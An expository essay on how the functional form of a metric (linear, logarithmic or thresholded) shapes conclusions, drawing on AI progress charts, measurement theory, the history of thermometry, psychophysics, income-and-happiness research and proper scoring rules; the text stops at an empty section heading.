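# Choosing the functional form of a metric: linear, logarithmic or thresholded

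## What the functional form of a metric is, and why it matters

A metric is a rule for turning something people can record, such as the number of exam questions a pupil answers correctly, into a number that stands for something they want to know, such as the pupil's grasp of algebra. The functional form of a metric is the mathematical form of that rule. In a linear metric, equal increases in the recorded quantity count as equal increases in whatever it stands for. In a logarithmic metric, multiplying the recorded quantity by a given factor always counts as the same increase, so going from 10 to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A thresholded metric has only two values, one for quantities below a cutoff and one for those above it.

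Two widely read charts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) differ in their functional form. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score per AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line, somewhat more steeply since 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every few months, so on a linear axis the curve stays near the bottom of the chart for years and then rises sharply. Although the charts cover much the same models and period, a reader would conclude from Epoch's that AI is improving steadily and from METR's that progress is accelerating dramatically. With a logarithmic axis, METR's curve also becomes nearly straight. More data of the same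 kind would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about which vertical axis is proportional to what the reader cares about.

### Two steps from a score to its meaning

Suppose a teacher asks a pupil to define 60 words, and the pupil knows 40 of them. The measured quantity is 40 out of 60, which the teacher can use to estimate the size of the pupil's vocabulary. If she drew the words at random from a dictionary, the relation between score and vocabulary size is linear, so a pupil who knows two thirds of the sample knows roughly two thirds of the dictionary. If she picked mostly rare words, the relation is curved, and a pupil with a low score may still have a large vocabulary. The construct, meaning what the teacher ultimately wants to know, is the pupil's command of the language. Its relation to vocabulary size is almost certainly curved, because the first thousand words help a speaker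 far more than the twentieth thousand.

An AI test works the same way. We infer "skill at problems of this kind" from "solved 60% of these coding problems", and then infer "ability as a programmer" from that skill. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes an instrument's raw reading, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test items), from the measurement outcome, which is the ability that a statistical model infers from the reading. Each step has its own functional form, so a chart of scores over time combines the effects of both forms with any change in the ability itself.

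How precisely the analyst must know the curvature of each step depends on the claim. The analyst can conclude that a pupil with 40 correct words probably has a better command of the language than one with 30 if each step tends upwards. Concluding that her command is a third better requires both steps to be proportional, or the analyst to know their curvature and correct for it. Test designers seldom try to support claims of this second kind. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that machine-learning researchers often select a metric because it ranks models correctly in some domain, without requiring the size of a difference to mean anything.

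### Kinds of scale

A monotone transformation re-expresses a scale so that values keep their order but the gaps between them may change. For example, pizzas 20, 30 and 40 centimetres across differ by equal steps in diameter. Their areas are about 314, 707 and 1,257 square centimetres, so the second step in area is 40% larger than the first. The pizzas rank the same on both scales, but the relative size of the steps depends on which scale is used. A customer who cares about the amount of food has good reason to use area, while one who needs the pizza to fit on a small table has good reason to use diameter.

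The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the transformations they tolerate, that is, by what one can do to the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. Leaving aside numbers that are mere names, like those on football shirts, there are three types:

- An **ordinal** scale carries order and nothing else. Stevens's classic case is the hardness of minerals. A geologist could square or cube every value on it and lose no information.
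- On an **interval** scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps stay equal in the conversion, while the idea that 20 degrees is "twice as hot" as 10 does not outlive it, since 68 is not twice 50.
- A **ratio** scale has a true zero. One can multiply all its values by a constant, as in going from inches to feet, and a plank that was twice as long as another still is.

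Stevens pointed out that calendar dates form an interval scale and durations a ratio scale. Twenty minutes is twice as long as ten, but it makes no sense to call the year 2000 twice the year 1000. Any claim about speed or acceleration compares gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale, while "three times better" needs a ratio scale. Perrier applies the scheme to AI and classes a model's leaderboard rank as ordinal, a hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers as interval, and training time or energy consumption as ratio.

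The scale type of a set of numbers depends on the question being asked and on what else is known about the numbers. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, illustrate this with a reception where the hosts handed out consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door. When ticket 126 won, one guest checked whether it was hers, using the number as a name. She then looked round and remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. A man holding number 56 realised that he had come too early to win, using only the order. All three uses were valid, but the count and the order relied on knowing that the hosts had numbered the tickets in sequence.

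Velleman and Wilkinson also noted that percentages do not fit properly into Stevens's scheme, because they have a limit at both ends. Most AI benchmarks produce percentages. A model that solves 40% of a set of problems has solved twice as many as one that solves 20%, but without further evidence we can conclude little more than that the first model is more able.

### The curves that recur

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On the decibel scale, for example, each tenfold increase in a sound's power adds 10 decibels, however loud the sound was to begin with. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

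For probabilities, analysts often prefer log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If a tennis player's odds of beating a certain opponent triple each year, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%. Her yearly gains shrink in percentage points (25, then 15, then 6), but her log-odds rise by the same 1.1 each year. The logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x back to a probability. It is shaped like a stretched S, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at either end.

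A threshold replaces the curve with a step. In a driving test, for example, a learner who misses the standard by one fault gets the same result as one who misses it by twenty.

Floor and ceiling effects arise when a test is too hard or too easy to distinguish between the people or systems taking it. Nearly all mathematics students would get full marks on a times-table test and nearly all toddlers would get zero, so the scores would not show differences in ability within either group. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes these effects in its statistical model of AI test scores. The model assumes that a score rises roughly linearly with capability in the middle range and stays at 0% or 100% when the test is too hard or too easy, with a logistic curve to smooth the transitions. If this is even approximately right, scores should level off near 100% as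 a test becomes too easy, so a plateau there is poor evidence that the models have stopped improving.

### Three models, six trends

An invented example shows the effect of the choice. Three successive models succeed at a single step of a job with probability 0.90, 0.95 and 0.975. Most jobs have many steps, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the simplest rule for combining them: if every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then a task of L steps succeeds with probability p^L. Success therefore falls to a chosen level s at ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

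| Metric | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at one step | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | Slowing: +5 points, then +2.5 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the error rate | −1.00 | −1.30 | −1.60 | Steady: −0.30 each time |
| Log-odds of success at one step | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.66 | Almost steady: +0.75, then +0.72 |
| Steps at which success falls to 50% | 6.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | Doubling each time |
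| Success on a 50-step task | 0.5% | 7.7% | 28% | Speeding up: +7 points, then +20 |
| Solves 50-step tasks at least a quarter of the time | No | No | Yes | Nothing, then a sudden arrival |

Every row describes the same three models, whose error rates halve from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Halving always subtracts the same amount on a logarithmic scale, so the second row changes in equal steps. Engineers speak of "nines of reliability" (90% is one nine, 99% is two), and Fogelson and colleagues use the phrase for this logarithm with its sign reversed. Each new model adds 0.3 of a nine.

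A metric such as "success on whole tasks" also has no fixed curvature. If the tasks had 10 steps instead of 50, the three models would score 35%, 60% and 78%, and progress would seem to slow. The apparent acceleration on 50-step tasks is also temporary. Two further halvings of the error rate would raise the score to 53% and then 73%, so the gains would go from 7 points to 20, to 25, and back to 20 as the score approached 100%. An observer could therefore report either acceleration or slowdown, depending on which models they compared.

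Sinha and colleagues conclude from this arithmetic that tests made of short tasks may create an "illusion" of slowing progress, since ever smaller gains per step are enough to keep the length of feasible tasks growing exponentially. The arithmetic is sound, but in calling the slowdown an illusion they assume that task length is what people value. They argue for this on the grounds that employers often pay for labour by the hour. The slowdown is real for someone who hands a model one step at a time and checks every result, because the first row of the table is the relevant one for them.

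The rule p^L is a simplification because it assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and experiments show that real models can violate this. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, told them at every turn which word to look up, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model in this trial fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate per step rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, but this effect disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. On other repetitive tasks, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy was nearly perfect on short sequences and then collapsed around a characteristic length,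 faster than a constant error rate allows. The constant-rate rule failed on all 19 curves examined. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would instead do better than the rule predicts. The 50-step figures in the table therefore hold only if steps are independent, and for a real system the relationship between per-step accuracy and task success needs to be measured.

### Claims that depend on the scale

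The three models rank in the same order in every row where their scores differ, which is true of any monotone transformation by definition. Claims about a cutoff also still hold if we convert the cutoff along with the scale. For example, under the independence rule, the models that solve 50-step tasks at least a quarter of the time are exactly those that succeed at a single step at least 97.3% of the time.

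Claims about the pace of progress depend on the metric's functional form. Given any three values in ascending order, some monotone transformation makes the second gap larger than the first, another makes it smaller, and a third makes them equal. Even a reliable ordering of models therefore gives no information about whether progress is speeding up. How many times better one model is than another also depends on the functional form. The third model in the table is 1.08 times as good as the first by success at one step, 4 times as good by error rate and about 55 times as good by success on 50-step tasks.

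An order-preserving change to a metric keeps the same model ahead when the comparison rests on one measured quantity, but it can reverse the ranking when the comparison averages several, as most AI leaderboards do. Suppose one model succeeds at 90% of steps in one type of work and 99% in another, while a rival succeeds at 95% in both. The rival has the higher average success per step, 95% to 94.5%. If each figure is converted to success on 50-step tasks before averaging, the rival falls behind, 7.7% to 30.5%. Stevens pointed out in 1946 that the item at the median of a set stays at the median under every order-preserving transformation, whereas an item at the mean stays at the mean only under linear ones.

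The same problem affects comparisons between competitors over time. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one developer who spends exponentially more on training each year and another whose budget stays fixed, so that it improves only through cheaper hardware and better algorithms. They assume both follow METR's time-horizon trend, with a doubling time of about seven months, and estimate that the developer with the fixed budget moves along it at roughly 55% of the other's speed. The leader's advantage in time horizon keeps growing through 2040, where the projection ends, but its advantage in the chance of completing a task of four minutes, one hour or four hours grows for a while and then shrinks towards zero. Both results come from the same trend, which the researchers offer as a stylised estimate, not a forecast. The gap shrinks only because of the form of the metric. A probability cannot exceed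 100%, so two developers who both keep improving towards that limit must end up close together on it, however much their models differ in the length of task they can complete.

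## Measurement theory: when data can fix the form of a scale

Whether a lead is growing or shrinking can depend on the form of the metric, so we would like to work out the right form from data. But this is circular, because to learn how a reading depends on the thing measured, we would have to plot readings against true values, and if we had the true values we would not need the instrument. Physicists took most of a century to deal with this problem for temperature. Psychologists have had less success with it in measuring sensation, memory and ability.

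### How thermometry got round the circularity

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructs the history in a book. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book, lays out the circularity in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We cannot observe X, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. To do this, we need a law, X = f(Y). To test that law, we would need values of both X and Y, but we have no values of X.

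Early thermometer makers marked the level of the liquid in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into equal parts, which assumes that the liquid expands linearly with temperature. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the two ends but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. Except for water close to freezing, the liquids ranked bodies from cold to hot in the same order, so the dispute was about the size of the differences in temperature.

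In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to produce water of known temperature by mixing freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that equal amounts should end up exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 in a mixture with a calculated temperature of 40, while an alcohol one read 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But to support a linear relation between mercury's expansion and temperature, he had assumed another without testing it, namely that water needs the same amount of heat for each extra degree. John Dalton argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy that they must be cooler. Both relied on theories of heat as a material substance, which physicists later abandoned.

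In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, since a body cannot have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test of "comparability". When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer read 360.5 °C if made with one kind of glass and 354 °C if made with another. Two air thermometers filled at different pressures stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this showed air to be more consistent than its rivals without proving it correct. NYU's notes add that Regnault did not establish that air expands linearly with temperature.

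Comparability, the requirement that instruments agree with each other, can disqualify an instrument, but it can't determine the functional form of the scale. If two thermometers always agree, they will still agree after we replace every reading with its square or its logarithm. The same holds for AI benchmarks. If two versions of a test give every model the same score, the test is consistent, but the relation between score and ability could still be any increasing function.

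Theory narrowed the choice of temperature scale but left some freedom. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of heat taken in to heat given out by an ideal engine running between them. That ratio depends only on the two temperatures, not on any particular liquid or gas. Nobody can build the ideal engine, so Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the same values, and he estimated how far real gases deviate from the ideal. Those estimates themselves required temperature measurements, so scientists still had to correct their values step by step. Thomson's first definition, from 1848, had made every degree yield the same amount of work from a unit of heat, which makes it a logarithmic function of temperature on today's scale. Both scales put bodies in the same order, but the 1854 scale stayed close to the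 air thermometer and made the laws simpler.

### Getting gaps out of an order

For some quantities, we can easily check the gaps between values by physically combining objects. For example, the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their separate lengths. Psychological attributes, such as the pain of a headache, can't be added this way, and in 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that they therefore could not be measured.

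The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that the conclusion was wrong, as did the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, independently, in 1964. Their theory, called additive conjoint measurement, requires a ranking of outcomes that two factors jointly affect. For example, people might rank nine rooms, one for every combination of three temperatures and three humidity levels, from least oppressive (1) to most oppressive (9). The table shows two invented rankings.

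| Room | A: dry | A: damp | A: wet | B: dry | B: damp | B: wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hot | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Very hot | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose for now that temperature and humidity each contribute a fixed amount and that the contributions add. In ranking A, the warm wet room (4) is worse than the hot dry room (3). Both differ from the warm dry room in one respect, so going from dry to wet must add more than going from warm to hot. The very hot dry room (7) is worse than the hot wet room (6), so going from hot to very hot must add more than going from dry to wet. The step from hot to very hot is therefore larger than the step from warm to hot. We can compare these two temperature steps using only the ranking because we compared each with the same humidity step.

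With only nine rooms, the ranking only loosely limits the sizes of the gaps between levels. Contributions of 0, 3 and 8 for temperature and 0, 2 and 4 for humidity reproduce ranking A, but so do 0, 3 and 9 for temperature. Using more closely spaced temperatures and humidities narrows the limits. An experimenter could find the humidity at which a warm room feels exactly as oppressive as a hot dry one, then find the temperature at which a dry room matches a hot room at that humidity. The steps from warm to hot and from hot to this new temperature add equally to oppressiveness, since both balance the same change in humidity. Repeating the procedure produces a series of equal steps, which gives an interval scale.

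All of this assumes that the contributions add up, and the ranking alone can show that they don't. Single cancellation requires the rows to be in the same order in every column, and the columns to be in the same order in every row. Both rankings pass. Double cancellation is stricter and combines two comparisons. In ranking B the hot dry room (3) is worse than the warm damp one (2), so going from warm to hot must add more than going from dry to damp. The very hot damp room (8) is worse than the hot wet one (7), so going from hot to very hot must add more than going from damp to wet. Together, these mean that going from warm to very hot must add more than going from dry to wet, so the very hot dry room must be worse than the warm wet one. But ranking B puts the very hot dry room at 4 and the warm wet one at 5, so no set of contributions and no rescaling of oppressiveness can make it additive.

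*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) applied the theory to real, noisy data on 490 released prisoners. The data were nine yes-or-no facts about each prisoner that a parole board used for predictions. Perline and colleagues grouped the prisoners by total score and recorded what share of each group met each item. A table of eight groups and nine items contains 4,704 three-by-three grids to check for violations of double cancellation. They warn that even finding no violations would not prove additivity.

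Their table also violates single cancellation. Among people with a total score of 4, 12% had two or fewer prior convictions and 40% had at least six months of recent work or schooling. Among those with a score of 6, the shares were 64% and 58%, so the order of the two items reversed. That group had 86 members, so the six-point difference is about five people. The original theory treats each inequality as either true or false, so it has no rule for deciding whether a difference of five people is a real violation or due to chance. Statisticians have since developed tests that allow for chance.

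Even perfect data cannot fully determine the form of a scale. Luce and Narens (1983) note that physicists usually represent such structures by multiplying the two contributions instead of adding them, as when momentum is mass times velocity. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and fits the same order equally well. Equal differences on the additive scale are equal ratios on the multiplicative one. A grid that passes every cancellation test therefore rules out most scales but leaves at least two, one the logarithm of the other, and choosing between them requires information beyond the data.

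### Michell's charge against psychology

The psychologist Joel Michell used conjoint measurement to criticise his own field. He argued that psychologists have assumed, without testing it, the empirical hypothesis that attributes such as ability are quantities, so that one difference in ability can equal another. Stevens's broad definition of measurement as the assignment of numbers to things according to a rule made this assumption easier, since any scoring key satisfies the definition. The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* reports Klaas Sijtsma, a specialist in mental testing, as observing that psychology would have to change a great deal if it took the criticism seriously.

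Some psychologists reply that they have run the test. The Rasch model, a statistical model of test answers explained in a later section, has the additive structure that Luce and Tukey described. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes Hubert Brogden's 1977 claim that data fitting the model must satisfy cancellation, so that people and test items share an interval scale. Other researchers dispute this, and the parole data suggest a reason for caution. The model fitted the data well overall, but six of the nine items failed when Perline and colleagues checked whether each stayed equally difficult across score groups.

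Michell has also objected that models of this kind, oddly, lose their equal units when the data have too little noise. The size of a gap in ability comes from how gradually the chance of success rises. If the items were so precise that everyone above a certain level passed and everyone below it failed, the data would contain only an order. A defender can answer that a probability of success carries more information than a bare pass or fail, so a sharper item does reveal less about distances. That answer works only if the variation comes from ability itself and not from distractions, ambiguous wording or other faults of the test.

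Another, more practical reply came from Norman Cliff, who complained in 1973 that theories built on axioms handle inconsistent data poorly, and asked for one striking example of their value in psychology. The best-known application since then is the formal proof behind prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, rather than a scale of any mental ability.

The history of temperature suggests that Michell's demand is too strict for useful work, since thermometers were informative for generations before anyone could justify their divisions. But the demand seems right for claims that two gaps are equal. For example, a school needs evidence that ability is quantitative before it reports that two classes improved by the same amount.

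### Interactions that a change of scale removes

When one school class improves more than another, statisticians call the result an interaction, because the effect of one factor (time) depends on another (class). *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that such findings can easily depend on the scale. Loftus imagined a memory experiment that tests recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall is better throughout in the first condition and falls more steeply in the second, which suggests that people forget faster in the second. He then drew four rising curves that might connect the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. Under two of the curves, people do forget faster in the second condition. Under another, they forget equally fast in both, and under the last, they forget more slowly in the second.

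The same thing happens with simple numbers. In the table below, the scores are words recalled out of 100.

| Case | After 5 s | After 20 s | Fall in score | Fall in log₁₀ of score | Rise in 1,000 ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing, condition 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| No crossing, condition 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.30 | 25 |
| Crossing, condition 1 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 0.43 | 20.8 |
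| Crossing, condition 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.18 | 8.3 |

In the upper pair, people in condition 1 lose twice as many words as people in condition 2. On a logarithmic scale both conditions lose the same amount, since both scores halve. With reciprocals, condition 2 loses twice as much. Taking reciprocals is an ordinary choice, equivalent to switching from words per minute to minutes per word.

In the lower pair, condition 1 starts ahead of condition 2 (80 to 60) and finishes behind it (30 to 40). Any order-preserving scale keeps 80 above 60 and 30 below 40, so the drop from 80 to 30 contains the whole drop from 60 to 40 and is always larger. Loftus therefore accepted only crossover interactions when a researcher knows nothing about the curve except that it rises.

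Partial knowledge of the curve can help. Loftus showed that if equal gains in the underlying quantity produce smaller and smaller gains in the score, a score gap that widens towards the top reflects a widening gap in the underlying quantity. On such a test, two pupils who go from 50 and 60 points to 70 and 90 have moved further apart, because the gap between their scores grew even though the test compresses high scores. But if a researcher knows that the curve is S-shaped and not where it bends, she can conclude no more than if she knew only that it rises. Many AI benchmarks probably have S-shaped curves.

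*Buy three but get only two*, a later extension of this work, offers a convenient check for experiments with two factors at two levels each. These experiments have three effects, one for each factor and one for the interaction. The smallest is always uninterpretable, because a curved relation between the score and the underlying quantity could have produced it. In the upper pair above, the interaction is the smallest effect.

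Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues returned to this warning 33 years later in *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions* (2011), with examples from research on forgetting and ageing. They looked at citations and textbooks, questioned psychology students and staff, and found that the field had mostly failed to distinguish interactions that rescaling can remove from those it cannot.

### What this means for claims of acceleration

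The previous section showed that an order-preserving change of scale can always remove the acceleration from a single rising series. It also described two developers whose gap in time horizon widens while their gap in success rate narrows. This is a removable interaction, because both developers improve and the leader stays ahead.

With a second series, we can get evidence that does not depend on the scale by comparing times instead of scores. Suppose one developer took twelve months to go from 40% to 60% on a benchmark, and another later took six. The second was twice as fast over the same interval, and this ratio holds under any monotone transformation of the scores, because the transformation changes the end points identically for both developers. A single series cannot provide such a ratio, because it passes through each score only once. The second developer's greater speed does not show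 that the frontier is accelerating, since it may be easier to follow than to lead.

A sudden bend in a trend is also somewhat better evidence of a real change in pace than gradual curvature is. A rescaling could straighten the trend only if the new scale bent at exactly that score. If several developers at different scores all speed up in the same month, and the leaders had earlier passed through the lower scores without changing pace, no single rescaling can straighten every series. An analyst would still have to rule out a change in the test itself that month.

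### Two laws of sensation

Fechner and Stevens arrived at different forms for the same construct, the strength of a sensation, because they used different procedures. Gustav Fechner built on Ernst Weber's finding that the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is roughly a constant fraction of that stimulus. If the fraction is 2%, a person holding 100 grams notices an extra 2 grams, and a person holding 1,000 grams notices an extra 20. In 1860, Fechner proposed counting every just noticeable step as the same amount of sensation. In this example, each step multiplies the stimulus by 1.02, so the number of steps, and therefore the sensation, grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

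Nearly a century later, Stevens had people listen to tones and assign each a number in proportion to how loud it seemed. The numbers followed a power law, with sensation proportional to the stimulus raised to a fixed exponent. For loudness, the exponent is about 0.3 when the stimulus is measured as sound power, so perceived loudness doubles with every 10 decibels. For electric shock, Stevens reported an exponent well above 1, so the reported sensation grew faster than the current.

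The two laws disagree widely about how much louder one sound is than another. If a listener can just hear a sound at 0 decibels, 80 decibels is twice as loud as 40 under Fechner's law but sixteen times as loud under Stevens's, which counts four doublings in between. Yet both laws put all sounds in the same order, and raising a fixed number to the power of each value on Fechner's scale gives Stevens's scale. Luce and Narens describe this choice between a scale and its logarithm. Fechner assumed that just noticeable steps are equal, Stevens that the numbers people give are proportional to what they feel, and a ranking of sounds cannot test either assumption. The purpose of the scale can sometimes settle the choice. Counting noticeable steps is the natural way to predict whether listeners can tell two sounds apart, whereas Stevens's numbers are more relevant to predicting how loud people will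 say a machine is.

### A plateau made by a low ceiling

The sensation laws concern rescalings that keep all the information in a measurement, but a measure with few possible answers also loses some of that information. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and scales with floors and ceilings among the situations where interactions appear or vanish depending on the choice of scale. A long dispute about income and happiness depended partly on such a measure.

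In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with the logarithm of income and then levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. They had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a continuous scale and collected more than a million reports from people during their daily lives. He found that well-being rises linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below.

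A yes-or-no question can create a plateau in the data even when happiness keeps rising with income. In an invented example, happiness runs from 0 to 100, and each doubling of income adds 10 points to the average. Happiness at each income is normally distributed around that average, with a standard deviation of 15. If everyone above 40 answers yes when asked whether they are happy, the share of yes answers is 75%, 91%, 98% and 99.6% at average levels of 50, 60, 70 and 80. Average happiness rises in equal steps, but the share of yes answers almost stops rising because nearly everyone already says yes. If people answered yes only above 70, the shares would be 9%, 25%, 50% and 75%, with no plateau.

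Kahneman and Killingsworth settled their disagreement by reanalysing the 2021 data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that the questions from 2010 had a ceiling and could not distinguish degrees of happiness. The questions were labelled as a measure of happiness but measured something closer to unhappiness.

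The plateau was partly real, however. *Income and emotional well-being* reports that the reanalysis also found it in the continuous data, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the least happy people get happier as income rises to $100,000 and then stop, people in the middle range get happier linearly, and the happiest people's happiness rises faster above $100,000. Killingsworth's straight line had averaged over these different shapes.

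These results differ in how much they depend on the scale. The conclusion that the rise is linear in the middle, or speeds up at the top, depends on assuming that equal distances on the response scale are equal amounts of happiness and that income belongs on a logarithmic axis. The plateau among the least happy depends on neither assumption. If people at $100,000 and $200,000 report the same level, any order-preserving scale will give them the same level. But this holds only if the line is exactly flat. If happiness in that group rises too slightly for the data to detect, a different scale could make that rise look as large as the gains in the other groups.

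## Decision theory: deriving the form from how the number will be used

An engineer who measures loudness for a practical purpose can choose the form in which equal steps are equally valuable to her. She may not need to know whether Fechner's or Stevens's law gives the right form, which a ranking of sounds cannot show. If a rise from 20 to 30 on her scale is worth as much to her as a rise from 70 to 80, a chart of the scores will correctly show whether the gains she cares about are growing or shrinking. To build such a scale, she needs to know how much different changes in loudness would help or harm her, which is often easier to find out than the true scale of a sensation or an ability.

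### Costs that add, ratios that matter and single cutoffs

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer 10,000 customer emails a month, and staff spend five minutes correcting each wrong answer. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% saves 500 minutes a month, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. Each mistake adds the same amount of staff time, so the company should measure accuracy on a linear scale.

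A water company that removes bacteria in stages needs a logarithmic scale. If each stage removes 90% of the remaining bacteria and costs the same to run, a source with 1,000 bacteria per litre needs one stage fewer than a source with 10,000, and a source with 100 needs two fewer. Each tenfold reduction in the source's concentration therefore saves the cost of one stage. If multiplying a quantity x by any given factor changes its value by the same amount for every x, and the value is continuous in x, then the value must have the form a·log(x) + b.

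For the driver of a lorry 4 metres tall, a bridge with a clearance of 4.1 metres is as good as one with 6 metres, and one with 3.9 metres is useless. A threshold metric suits this case because one known cutoff determines one action. A road planner has to consider every lorry on the route, so she values a clearance by the number of lorries that fit under it. Each driver's value is a step, but many steps at different heights add up to a gradual curve. If the heights are evenly spread, the curve is a straight line. If each doubling of height covers the same number of lorries, with as many between 2 and 4 metres tall as between 4 and 8, the curve is logarithmic. A smooth metric can therefore be the right choice even when every user has a cutoff.

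### Scores for forecasts

Statisticians have made this idea exact for forecasts of yes-or-no events. Suppose a grower can pay £2 to cover her plants overnight, and a frost would kill uncovered plants worth £20. Leaving them uncovered costs her, on average, £20 times the probability of frost, so she should cover them whenever that probability is above 10%. Her cutoff, c, is the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. If the cover cost £16, her cutoff would be 80%.

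We can score a forecast by how much worse off it leaves a user than perfect foresight would have. As a fraction of the possible loss, covering the plants on a mild night wastes c, the price of the cover. Leaving them uncovered on a frosty night costs an extra 1 − c, since the grower loses the plants but saves the price of the cover.

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the probability she believes. If frost counts as 1 and no frost as 0, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper rule, because a forecaster who believes frost has a 70% chance would get her lowest average penalty by announcing 100%.

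Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, present a result that goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989). Under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of the extra losses borne by users who act at different probability cutoffs. Choosing a proper score therefore means deciding how much weight to give each cutoff.

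| Score | Weight on cutoff c | Penalty for forecast p if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (1 minus accuracy) | All on c = 1/2 | 1 if p is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 if p is above 1/2, otherwise 0 |
| Brier score | 2 at every c | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Logarithmic score | 1 / (c(1 − c)) | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

Multiplying each user's loss by the weight and integrating over the cutoffs gives the penalties. If the event happens after a forecast of p, every user with a cutoff c above p failed to act and lost an extra 1 − c. With a weight of 2 everywhere, the penalty is the integral of 2(1 − c) from p to 1, which is (1 − p)². If the event does not happen, every user with a cutoff below p acted needlessly and lost an extra c, so the penalty is the integral of 2c from 0 to p, which is p². These two penalties are the Brier score, the squared difference between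 forecast and outcome. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the penalty when the event happens is the integral of 1/c from p to 1, which is −ln p. When it does not happen, the penalty is the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to p, which is −ln(1 − p).

An evaluator who chooses the Brier score implicitly assumes that users' cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the logarithmic score instead spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the cutoff. Cutoffs between 0.1% and 1% then count about as much as cutoffs between 50% and 91%, because each range covers about a tenfold change in the odds. The Brier score gives the lower range 0.9% of the weight and the upper range 41%.

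The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year, and an engineer estimates 0.1%. Her expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of a colleague who says 1%, while her expected logarithmic score is 25% worse. Her error only affects people with cutoffs between 0.1% and 1%, such as a town for which evacuation would cost 0.5% of what a flood would destroy. The Brier score gives such towns almost no weight. The logarithmic score has the opposite drawback, because the weight it gives to cutoffs grows without limit towards 0 and 1. If an event happens after a forecast of exactly zero, the penalty is infinite, because the score includes losses to users with cutoffs of one in a million, one in a billion and so on, even if no such users exist.

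Accuracy suits only people for whom a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, and proper scoring rules were rare at all three. However, the mixture result assumes that each decision is independent of the others. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds has to give them to the ten patients who need them most, whatever the probabilities are, so a metric of how well a model ranks patients is more suitable there.

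### What a cutoff costs

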